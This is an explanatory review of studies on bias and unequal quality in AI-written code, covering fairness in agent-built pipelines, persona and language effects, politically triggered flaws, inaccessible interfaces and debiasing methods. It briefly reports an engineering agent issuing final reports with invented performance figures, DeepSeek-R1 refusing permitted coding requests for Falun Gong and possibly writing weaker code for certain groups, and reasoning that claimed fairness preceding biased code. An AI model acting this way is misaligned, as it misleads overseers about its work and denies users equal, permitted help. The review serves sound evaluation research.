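Sometimes a predictive model needs a protected attribute to be accurate for everyone. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with the same score. Women with a score of seven were about as likely to reoffend as men with a score of five. COMPAS did not take sex into account, so a judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would detain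 some women who posed less risk than men who went free. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men for this reason.

Medical evidence is more mixed. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted whether cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 patients. They compared a model that included race and ethnicity with one that didn't, and counted patients as high-risk if their predicted chance of recurrence was at least 5%.

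| Measure | Without race and ethnicity | With race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Missed recurrences, white patients | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Missed recurrences, Black patients | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Missed recurrences, Hispanic patients | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Missed recurrences, Asian and Pacific Islander patients | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Largest gap between groups in false alarms | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |

Including race and ethnicity reduced missed recurrences in every minority group, but it increased them among white patients and tripled the gap in false alarms. Khor and colleagues consider a missed recurrence much more harmful than an unnecessary test, which favours the model with race and ethnicity for minority patients. But the groups were small and the estimates uncertain, and Black and white patients did slightly better with the model without race and ethnicity by the study's measure of overall clinical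 benefit. The result supports testing both versions more than a general rule about race.

A model may also need a protected attribute to interpret another column. If medical records are less complete for Black patients, for instance, the absence of a recorded family history of cancer is less informative for them. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* tests a screening algorithm that can weight family history differently for Black participants.

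A model trained to equalise outcomes without using a protected attribute can rely on a proxy for it. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that hired on experience alone, in a population where women averaged about 5 years and men 11. They then trained a model to bring the hiring rates closer together without using sex as an input to its decisions. The model used hair length as a substitute for sex. It rejected some short-haired women whom the original rule would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men. The researchers prove that, for a given pair of selection rates, setting a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as any rule that can't use group membership, but separate thresholds may not be lawful.

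A column left out of `columns` can stay in the database. A lender can train its model without sex as an input and still use past applicants' recorded sex to compare approval and error rates, where it may lawfully hold that information. If a generated pipeline deletes the column when it loads the data, the model's inputs are the same, but later steps can't make the comparison.

### Pipelines built by agents

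Some systems, called *machine-learning engineering agents*, now build whole pipelines with little human involvement. Given a dataset and a plain-language request, an agent writes a pipeline, measures its accuracy, and repeatedly revises it. It usually returns the version that predicts best on data held back from training. If accuracy is the only criterion, the agent will tend to keep any protected attribute or proxy that improves the score.

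In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two such agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to each build a classifier for malignant lesions from more than 17,000 images of skin conditions, labelled with the patient's skin tone. AIDE used a mix of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and MLZero used GPT-4.1. The researchers wrote four versions of the request, from a dermatologist's informal description to one that suggested specific fairness methods, and ran each agent seven times on each version.

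The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They measured unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest AUC across skin tones.

With the informal request, about half of MLZero's pipelines used skin tone as an input, and none of AIDE's did. AIDE's pipelines were more accurate overall and had a smaller gap between skin tones. This is weak evidence for leaving skin tone out, because the agents also differed in their language models and search methods. Every pipeline from both agents had an AUC at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists, and a much larger gap between skin tones than the best of three pipelines written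 by experts.

Asking for fairness changed the code but did not improve the results. Under the most detailed request, all seven of AIDE's pipelines measured fairness and included steps to improve it, often by giving more weight to images of under-represented skin tones. But the classifiers' ability to recognise cancer on the darkest skin was often close to chance, and checking the column list would not have revealed this.

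The agents' own reports were not a safe substitute for testing either. Richter and colleagues found that a bug in AIDE caused some runs to end without a working pipeline, but the agent still produced final reports with invented performance figures. The researchers had to fix the software before running the experiment.

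## Whether code quality depends on who asks or who it is for

A model that writes fair rules could still write worse code for some users. Researchers test this with tasks unrelated to demographics, such as programming puzzles, so that any consistent difference in the code must come from the information the model was given about the user or client.

### How identity reaches a coding assistant

An assistant can have information about users who haven't described themselves. The company that runs the tool usually adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user may never see, and this can name an employer or client. A memory feature can add facts from earlier conversations, and an account profile can add a country or job title. The request itself may name a customer, and its language suggests where the user comes from. All of this enters the model's context along with the programming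 task, so it can change the probability of each token of code.

Some adaptation is useful. A beginner may want more explanation than an expert, for example, but neither wants a program that fails.

### Programs for 18 personas

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave 1,055 puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each model received every puzzle once without a user description and once with each of 18 personas. The personas combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years). The researchers analysed 20,045 responses from Gemini and 16,117 from GPT-OSS.

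The persona descriptions clearly affected the models' output. About 65% of Gemini's answers contained a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and about a third included at least four words in the persona's language. GPT-OSS almost never included a greeting, but it mentioned nationality in 70% of its reasoning traces, the text it generates before an answer. Greetings don't make a program worse, so the researchers also measured the code itself.

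A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test. Without a persona, Gemini solved 67.58% of the puzzles. It solved fewer for all 18 personas, by between 0.19 and 3.60 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues report an average loss of 1.54 points, although the 18 losses in their results average 1.67. GPT-OSS solved 36.68% without a persona and between 3.41 and 5.69 points more with one. After correction for multiple comparisons, all 18 of GPT-OSS's gains were statistically significant, but only one of Gemini's losses was, the one for the Indian non-binary junior developer.

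Averaging the results for individual personas shows how much each attribute mattered. The maintainability index uses the length and complexity of code to estimate how easy it is to change. Higher scores are better.

| Persona | Gemini: correct | Gemini: maintainability | GPT-OSS: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 75.6 | 36.7% |
| Junior | 65.4% | 68.2 | 40.9% |
| Senior | 66.5% | 72.5 | 41.5% |
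| Woman | 66.0% | 69.7 | 41.5% |
| Man | 66.1% | 70.1 | 40.9% |
| Non-binary | 65.7% | 71.1 | 41.3% |
| Brazilian | 65.6% | 69.7 | 40.7% |
| Indian | 65.8% | 71.5 | 41.2% |
| Spanish | 66.3% | 69.7 | 41.8% |

Maintainability showed the clearest effect. Gemini's score fell for every persona, and the researchers measured the size of each fall with *Cliff's delta*:

δ = P(persona's program scores higher) − P(neutral program scores higher)

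For the Spanish junior woman, δ was −0.52. Assuming no ties, the neutral program scored higher in 76% of random pairs. The paper's abstract calls the maintainability effects negligible, with every δ below 0.15 in size, but in the detailed results, 16 of the 18 exceed the paper's cut-off for a negligible effect. GPT-OSS showed no significant effect on maintainability.

Experience accounts for most of the variation between personas. Gemini's code for juniors scored 4.3 points lower than its code for seniors, while its scores for women and men differed by only 0.4. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model writes longer, more explanatory code for juniors, which scores lower on the index. Some juniors might prefer that code. Experience isn't usually a protected attribute, but it correlates with age, so an assistant that adapts to it may treat younger and older developers differently.

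Style and security varied little between personas. On a ten-point style score, Gemini's code scored statistically significantly higher for seven personas than for the neutral prompt, but the effects were negligible, and GPT-OSS showed no significant differences. A security scanner found only 40 issues in all of Gemini's programs and 916 in GPT-OSS's, nearly all of low severity and with no clear pattern by persona. Programming puzzles rarely involve passwords, payments or databases, so they are a weak test of security.

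### Whether identity explains the difference

Prejudice does not easily explain the two models' opposite results. GPT-OSS can't have favoured each of 18 identities over the others, and the neutral prompt had no identity to disfavour. The extra context might have helped in some general way, but there is also a more ordinary explanation.

GPT-OSS sometimes reached its output limit while still reasoning, before finishing its answer. This happened on 275 of the 1,055 puzzles without a persona and on between 177 and 228 with one. The published accuracies match counts out of all 1,055 puzzles, so unfinished answers appear to count as failures. If so, GPT-OSS solved 49.6% of the puzzles it finished without a persona and about 51% with one, and most of the apparent improvement would then come from finishing more often. The comparison isn't exact, because the unfinished answers were mostly to hard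 puzzles, so the answers finished with a persona probably include more hard puzzles.

Gemini's results don't have this problem, because the researchers regenerated failed responses. But all 18 comparisons use the same single neutral run. If that run happened to go well, every persona would look worse, so the 18 losses aren't independent evidence. The researchers did check that repeated runs gave similar results, but they used 30 puzzles, where one extra failure changes the score by 3.3 points. That check could not have ruled out random differences as large as Gemini's average loss.

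Comparing personas with one another avoids the shared baseline and shows much smaller differences. Gemini's correctness scores for women, men and non-binary people were within 0.4 points of one another. GPT-OSS solved the fewest puzzles for the Indian non-binary junior and tied for the most for the Indian non-binary senior, a difference that is hard to attribute to nationality or gender, which the two personas share. Both models did worst for Brazilian personas and best for Spanish ones, but the gaps were only about one point.

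The prompt may also exaggerate the effect. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways to supply the persona and chose the one that produced the most references to it, a sentence telling the model it was assisting a developer with a certain background. A structured profile, which looks more like the data a real tool might supply, produced fewer references.

The study had no control prompt with an irrelevant but non-demographic description, such as a developer who cycles to work, so it can't separate the effect of identity from the effect of any extra sentence. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used a control of this kind to test whether naming a critical industry, such as nuclear power or health care, changes the security of code. Across six models, security scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for critical industries, a difference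 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). They flagged 10.5% of programs written for two ordinary sectors, online shopping and online education, so the lower rate was not specific to critical industries.

### Code for politically sensitive clients

The security company CrowdStrike reported a larger effect for named groups and places. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as web development and cryptography. They put the client in the system prompt, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or a financial institution run by Uyghurs. There were 121 settings, including one with no client or place, and each model received every task five times in every setting:

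50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model

With no trigger words in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt asked for code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the code had severe vulnerabilities. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to almost 50%. Earlier press reports gave a higher figure. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, repeats the claim that some groups received nearly twice as many flaws.

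DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some cases its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer, but its reply was only a refusal. The researchers ran the model's weights directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. This is firmer evidence of unequal treatment than the security figures, because a refusal is easy to recognise.

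The security figures depend on another language model, which scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against one person's scores for 85 responses. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between clients, but the model could create a false one if it gave worse scores to code that mentioned Tibet. The 85 responses, fewer than one per setting, are too few to rule that out.

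An individual result could also be due to chance. Each setting had 250 responses, of which 68 contained flawed programs in the Tibet setting and about 48 in the setting without triggers. If the responses were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 3% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike had 120 settings to compare with the baseline. It states that several triggers had statistically significant effects but doesn't describe the test. Chance is less likely given that Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had effects in the same direction.

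CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know the cause. It thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely and suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate these names negatively, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike also sells security products, including some for AI systems, and advertises them on the same page. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

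The only published attempt so far to reproduce the security effect has failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, a participant in the AI safety research programme MATS, reports four approaches tried with a collaborator. The first two tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, using a five-point score and then yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. The other two used general programming problems and 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, which checks code with scanners instead of a language model. The triggers made no noticeable difference in any of the four.

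The replication doesn't refute CrowdStrike's result, because it was much smaller and CrowdStrike had left out details of its tasks and scoring. In one of the tests, 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that share. The two teams evidently used very different tasks or standards.

No published study appears to have repeated the political test on newer models. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested DeepSeek-R1, but it returned code for only 43% of their prompts, and none of the prompts named a political or ethnic group. Their comparison of each industry with the baseline could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, so it might have missed an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

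### Requests in different languages

The language of a request has a better-documented effect than the identity of the person making it, as earlier results for database queries suggested. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested nine code-writing models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, with English and Chinese prompts and found that performance depended on the language. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) added Japanese and more recent models. It used problems from two programming contest sites, AtCoder and LeetCode, and from BigCodeBench, whose tasks are closer to ordinary software work. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. The figures below are the median share of problems solved over five runs.

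| Problems | Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder, level B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 76.2% | 49.7% | 69.3% |
| AtCoder, level D | o3-mini | 50.3% | 63.5% | 52.4% |
| AtCoder, level D | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.9% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| LeetCode, hard | o3-mini | 84.4% | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| LeetCode, hard | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.5% | 71.9% | 81.2% |
| BigCodeBench | o3-mini | 62.2% | 56.6% | 50.7% |
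| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Models didn't always do best in English. OpenAI's o3-mini did better in Japanese than in English on the harder AtCoder problems, but much worse on LeetCode. AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, and LeetCode in English and Chinese, so some of the gap may exist because the models saw the official versions in training. That doesn't easily explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did so much worse in Japanese than in English on AtCoder, where both versions were official. The LeetCode gap for o3-mini was also only seven of 32 problems.

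Translating the request first can make the code more or less accurate, depending on the model and how the translation is done. When Tokumasu and colleagues machine-translated AtCoder problems into English, accuracy rose by a median of 3.2 points for the open models and fell by 5.3 for the commercial ones. Wang and colleagues had found that the gap grew when a model translated its own prompts and shrank when a separate translation tool did it.

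Language can affect the comments a model writes as well as the correctness of its code. Tokumasu and colleagues found little difference between languages in the style or complexity of the code. However, *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that one model wrote correct comments 81% of the time in English and 11% in Chinese. A team that relies on those comments to review the code could miss errors.

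People who write in English as a second language may face a smaller version of the problem. Tokumasu and colleagues cite an experiment in which typos, paraphrases and changes in grammar made older models, including Codex, write less accurate code. The experiment didn't compare real groups of users, though, and none of these studies tested regional dialects.

### Interfaces that disabled people cannot use

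A model can also disadvantage people without having any information about them. Suppose it builds a payment page with a button that has an icon but no text label. A sighted customer recognises the icon, but a blind customer using a screen reader (software that reads the page aloud) may hear only "button" and not know what it does.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out what a page must do to avoid such barriers. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) checked 90 websites against them in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*. Three coding agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen 3.8 Max, built the sites, each of which was a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts. The researchers used three automated checkers and also went through each site as a user would, because some barriers appear only after someone opens a menu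 or fills in a form.

None of the 90 sites was fully accessible, and an average of 80.43 elements per site broke a guideline. Every site had text or other content with too little contrast, and some had missing labels or controls that didn't work from a keyboard. Tests with a small number of blind people supported the automated findings. An ordinary test of the software would have missed the problem, since 80 of the 90 sites did everything the researchers had asked for. The agents mentioned accessibility in nearly half of their readable reasoning traces, but none ran a check for it.

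The agents built more accessible sites when given a *Skill*, a file of instructions and tools for a particular kind of task. Huq and colleagues rebuilt 24 of the sites with a general accessibility Skill, and the average accessibility score rose from 88.06 to 92.13 out of 100. A Skill for colour contrast reduced contrast failures from 12.53% to 3.98%. No site became fully accessible with either Skill, and the general one lowered the average score for working features by 19.01 points. A company that adds such instructions therefore needs to retest features as well as accessibility.

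The choice of model matters too. AIMAC, a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation, which promotes digital accessibility, had 37 models build 28 kinds of web page in results updated in January 2026. The prompts didn't mention accessibility. For each type of fault on a page, the penalty is

penalty = w × (1 + k × log₂ N)

where N is the number of times the fault occurs. The weight w is 5 for critical faults, such as a missing form label, and 2 for serious ones, such as low contrast. The factor k limits the effect of repetition and is 0.33 for contrast. Ten low-contrast elements therefore add about 4.2 points, less than one missing label. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best median total, at 2.77, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the worst, at 10.65. Gemini's pages included 47 links without a name that a screen reader could announce and 29 form controls without labels.

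Human developers also build inaccessible sites, and models may do better. AIMAC's *Government* page reports an average of 9.4 faults on generated government pages, compared with 37.2 on real government sites. But different tools produced the two counts, and a real site has to do far more than a sample page. Automated checkers also miss many problems with keyboard navigation and the order in which a screen reader presents a page, so a page with no detected faults may still be unusable for some people.

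## Whether prompts, reasoning and automated review reduce the bias

The easiest remedy is asking the model for fair code. Huang and colleagues repeated their 334 tasks with a request to avoid bias by age, gender, region, education, occupation or race. In some versions they added one or two examples of unbiased code. In another, they told the model to think step by step, consider which attributes might cause bias and avoid using them. They also ran their counterfactual tests on finished code, gave the model the results and asked it to correct the bias. The table shows the percentage of functions biased on at least one of the six attributes.

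| Model | No remedy | Request | Request, two examples | Request, attribute reasoning | Request, test results | Request, attribute reasoning, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison | 17.96 | 31.14 | 33.83 | 33.53 | 5.99 | 6.29 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 60.78 | 59.88 | 45.21 | 35.63 | 26.05 | 7.49 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.51 | 35.33 | 64.97 | 38.92 | 13.17 | 10.18 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.05 | 40.42 | 60.78 | 27.54 | 3.89 | 0.30 |
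| GPT-4 | 59.88 | 36.23 | 68.56 | 32.34 | 10.48 | 4.79 |

The request alone cut GPT-4's score from 59.88% to 36.23%, but it hardly changed Claude-instant-1's and made the Google model's much worse. Adding two examples raised GPT-4's score to 68.56%, higher than with no remedy. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models handled the longer prompt poorly because it mentions protected attributes more often.

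Functions that wouldn't run could make a remedy look better than it was. The researchers stopped counting such functions as biased for this comparison, but the percentages still match counts out of all 334 tasks, so a function that failed to run appears to count as unbiased. Before any remedy, this change removed only three of GPT-4's 203 biased functions, so the effect is probably small unless a remedy broke more of the code.

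### Naming the columns to avoid

Newer models respond better to instructions, but the effect depends on the wording. Bui and colleagues added four instructions to their requests for if-statements and machine-learning pipelines. The table gives the average share of protected attributes that the models used.

| Instruction | If-statements | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| Avoid biased code | 58% | 90% |
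| Avoid biased code, think step by step | 48% | 82% |
| Avoid sensitive attributes | 47% | 66% |
| Avoid sensitive attributes, think step by step | 41% | 58% |

A general request for unbiased code had almost no effect. Even when the prompt banned sensitive attributes, two-thirds of them remained in the pipelines, perhaps because the model still had to determine which columns the ban covered. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was given the strictest of the four instructions and the task of predicting crime rates. It trained the classifier on race and the share of foreigners, and left out only favourite colour and favourite prime number, which its response described as irrelevant.

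Naming the banned columns in the prompt worked much better. When the prompt banned race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city and region, Llama 3.3 70B's use of protected attributes in pipelines fell from 89.1% to 4.2%, Qwen2.5 72B's from 78.7% to 2.9%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 71.2% to 9.3%. The much smaller CodeGemma 7B still used them 76.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues had also listed the attributes in their request but got weaker results, so the better figures are probably due partly to the newer models as well as to the wording.

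Chen and colleagues had similar success with GPT-4o. They explained what a protected attribute is, named the one they would test, and then asked which attributes the task needed. Their test found no biased functions across nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Because the test has a 10% threshold, some of these functions may still have used the attribute a little. A prompt that names only sex also gives the model no reason to leave out age.

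### What the examples show

Liu and colleagues found that even an example about apples could lead an earlier model to write a biased rule. Chen and colleagues chose their examples more carefully. For each dataset and attribute, they used three functions that had passed their bias test. One ignored the protected attribute, and the other two accepted it as an input but gave it little or no influence. In another version, each example also included an explanation of which attributes the task needed and which to avoid.

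The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's functions that were biased. "Reasoning" means the model had to explain its choice of attributes without seeing any examples. The last column is for a team of agents that received test results. The table omits race and region on Adult Income because the researchers found almost no bias there, with or without a remedy.

| Dataset and attribute | No remedy | Examples | Reasoning | Examples with reasoning | Agents with test results |
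|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 21 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult Income, age | 99 | 92 | 89 | 6 | 47 |
| Adult Income, sex | 78 | 41 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Adult Income, marital status | 93 | 79 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| COMPAS, age | 82 | 86 | 82 | 7 | 4 |
| COMPAS, sex | 74 | 42 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning alone removed most of the bias by sex and marital status on Adult Income but hardly any of the bias by age. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o recognises some attributes as protected more readily than others and needs explicit guidance about the rest. Examples with reasoning provided that guidance, and bias fell to 7% or less in every row.

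This result may not carry over to a new task. The examples solved the same problem the model was given, so it could have copied them. Two of the three examples also kept the protected attribute with "minimal influence", which could teach a model to keep the attribute's effect below the test's 10% threshold. To use this method, an organisation would need approved examples for each kind of decision, and a programmer who already has an approved function for the task may have little reason to generate another.

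### Giving the model its test results

Giving the model test results was the most effective remedy that Huang and colleagues tried. The results lowered GPT-4's bias score to 10.48% when combined with the simple request and to 4.79%, its lowest, when combined with attribute reasoning. To find out why, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to find the bias in its own biased functions. It recognised 39% of those biased by gender, 19% by age and 12.5% by education. Once it had the test results, the model could often correct bias that it hadn't found by itself.

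Several rounds of correction reduce the bias further. Ling and colleagues used their testing tool, Solar, to tell GPT-3.5-turbo which attributes had affected the outcome, then asked for a new version. The share of biased programs fell from 60.58% to 29.15% after one round, 15.39% after two and 8.77% after three. The share of correct choices about attributes rose from 66.60% to 85.66%. Most of the remaining bias concerned employment status, which still affected 7.72% of programs.

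Chen and colleagues divided the work among three agents, each an instance of the language model with its own instructions. The first wrote the function, and their test measured how many people's results depended on the protected attribute. The second used this figure to judge whether the function was biased. If it was, the third revised it, and the cycle repeated up to five times. On Adult Income, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

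All three studies scored the corrected code with the same kind of test that had supplied the feedback. Their results show that models can fix the faults a test detects, but not whether other faults remain. Huang and colleagues' standard test, for example, had no ages above 65, so a model could keep a rule that turned away people over 70 and still get a perfect score.

Correcting bias can also break other parts of the code. When Huang and colleagues compared ten randomly chosen functions before and after correction, three no longer did the same job. Deployers therefore have to repeat functional tests after correcting code for bias.

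### Conflicting results on reasoning

Some models always generate a reasoning trace before they answer, and a prompt such as "think step by step" makes other models do much the same. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this reduces bias in code.

Rabbi and colleagues told models to think step by step and "consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness". GPT-3.5-turbo's bias score rose from 60.58% to 72.65% and codechat-bison's from 40.06% to 55.51%, while CodeLlama-70B's fell slightly, from 28.34% to 25.72%. The paper's row for Claude 3 Haiku isn't evidence about this prompt, because it repeats the scores from the temperature experiment, which didn't use it. When the prompt also described the model as a fair and impartial developer, Claude's score rose from 36.33% to 48.78%. Ling and colleagues had already published the GPT-3.5-turbo figures, so the two papers count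 as one result for that model.

By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40% across nine models. They used the models' built-in reasoning where it existed and otherwise added "Let's think step-by-step!" to the prompt. They also scored code quality from 0 to 1 using PyLint, which checks Python code for likely errors and poor style.

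| Model | Biased programs, without reasoning | Biased programs, with reasoning | Quality, without reasoning | Quality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 78% | 21% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Llama2-13B | 80% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 56% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 51% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 59% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
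| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65% | 58% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The paper's summary of quality appears to swap the two figures for Llama-3.1-8B. The table lists them in the order that matches the model's scores on individual tasks.

The three models whose bias fell most also lost the most quality, and they account for 78% of the total reduction in bias. Sun and colleagues' static scan may find no biased condition in a function that a model never finished. The paper describes no step that excludes broken or unfinished programs, so these appear to count as unbiased.

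A low PyLint score doesn't prove that this happened. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B's medical programs averaged only 0.22, yet the scan labelled 97% of them biased, so they must have contained recognisable rules. But it is suspicious that bias tended to fall along with quality. When Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning limit rose from 64 tokens to 2,048, its bias rate fell from about 56% to 35% and its quality from 0.63 to 0.46, while Qwen3-8B's bias and quality barely changed. For the five models whose quality fell by no more than 0.04, reasoning reduced average bias only from 61% to 56%. A count of complete, working functions would settle the question.

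Differences between models explain part of the conflict. In Huang and colleagues' study, adding "think step by step" to the request also made GPT-3.5-turbo worse, raising its score from 35.33% to 49.10%. It raised GPT-4's score by about four points and lowered Claude-instant-1's by six. Both conflicting studies tested CodeLlama, but Rabbi and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version and Sun and colleagues used the 7-billion one.

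Rabbi and colleagues also mentioned fairness in their prompts, which Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided. A request for fairness might lead a model to reason about demographic groups and then write rules meant to help some of them, which a counterfactual test would count as bias. Neither study compared the same prompt with and without the mention of fairness, so this remains a guess. Rabbi and colleagues offer another explanation, that reasoning brings out stereotypes the model has already learned. If that were generally true, bias should also have risen in most of the models Sun and colleagues tested, but it rose only in Qwen3-8B.

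The detectors would also score some programs differently. Rabbi and colleagues' score leaves out programs that don't run, so broken code couldn't directly lower it. Sun and colleagues' scan would miss a biased rule if reasoning led the model to write it in an unfamiliar form. Together, the studies give little reason to expect reasoning alone to make code fairer. Prompts that asked the model to decide which attributes the task needed gave better results.

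### From biased reasoning to biased code

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the bias was already present in the reasoning. They had GPT-5.1 label each reasoning trace as biased or unbiased, then compared these labels with the labels for the code. In the medical tasks, 74.3% of the traces were biased, and 56.1% of those led to biased code. In all three kinds of task, biased traces were more likely than unbiased ones to precede biased code. GPT-5.1's labels matched human labels on 82% of a sample of 216 traces, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

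Some biased programs followed reasoning that sounded fair. In one example, a model wrote code to evaluate applicants to a course for computer teachers. Its reasoning included a warning against unfairly disadvantaging certain groups, but the code gave an extra point to anyone who was male or whose race was recorded as "minority" or "underrepresented".

The reasoning trace makes some code more likely, but no step checks the finished function against the stated intention. The intention in this example was also vague, since a wish not to disadvantage certain groups could lead to a rule that ignores race or one that awards points for it. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could approve code that does the opposite of what the explanation describes.

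### Rewriting the reasoning

Sun and colleagues' own remedy, ProbeDebias, corrects the reasoning before the model writes any code. It first adds a fixed sentence to the trace: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes." It then measures how surprising the model finds that sentence. If the sentence has m tokens, q₁ to qₘ, the measure is

loss = −(1/m) × Σ log p(qₜ | trace, q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

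A low loss means that the sentence is a likely continuation, which the method treats as a sign of bias. The loss might not track bias without training, so the researchers train a small set of extra weights to make the loss low after biased traces and high after unbiased ones, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

A second language model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites only the traces with a loss below a threshold. It removes any step that uses a protected attribute, keeps the relevant reasoning and shortens the text. The original model then writes the code from the new trace.

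The detector agreed with GPT-5.1's labels 86% of the time, compared with 61% for a keyword search. Across five models, the full method reduced the average share of biased programs from 56% to 9%, while quality hardly changed (0.77 to 0.76). A step-by-step prompt adapted from Huang and colleagues reduced bias to 19%, with quality at 0.69. The advantage over the prompt was smaller for the newer models. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt and ProbeDebias both reduced bias to 7%. On Qwen3-14B, the prompt reduced it to 10% and ProbeDebias to 8%. A deployer using those models would gain little from the extra training and the second model.

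Much of the benefit may come from shorter reasoning. When Qwen3-Max summarised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's flagged reasoning traces without instructions to remove bias, the share of biased programs fell from 58% to 30%. Removing the bias without summarising reduced it to 27%, and doing both reduced it to 9%. Changing a trace therefore changes the code, but the biased steps in the trace can't be the whole cause of the biased code.

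ProbeDebias reduced bias much less on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers applied it without retraining to 32 tasks from SocialBias-Bench, which covered new decisions such as housing and new attributes such as religion. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 60.0% to 54.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 320 programs in each condition. In the main experiment, the detector was trained on other models' traces from the same kinds of task, which probably helped it.

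### Teams of agents

Another approach is to assign agents the roles of a software team. Rabbi and colleagues used a system called FlowGen, with GPT-3.5-turbo in every role. In its "Waterfall" version, a requirements engineer turns the task into a specification, an architect designs the program, a developer writes it and a tester checks it. In the "Scrum" version, the agents first discuss the task.

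Waterfall's code was biased 24.49% of the time and Scrum's 31.33%. The paper compares Waterfall's figure with 60.58% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the GPT-3.5-turbo figure came from a different prompt and temperature. A developer agent working alone within FlowGen scored 35.95%, which is a fairer baseline. The scores leave out programs that didn't run, 14% of Waterfall's and 3% of the lone developer's. As a share of all 343 tasks, biased programs made up about 35% for the lone developer and 21% for Waterfall, so leaving out the failed programs doesn't explain the improvement.

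The early roles seem to matter most. Without a tester, the team's score was 20.78%. Removing the requirements engineer as well raised it to 36.97%, and removing the architect instead raised it to 33.07%. Rabbi and colleagues think that a written specification keeps the developer from using irrelevant attributes. Only 62% of the programs from the team without a requirements engineer ran, but the difference in scores is still unlikely to be due to chance.

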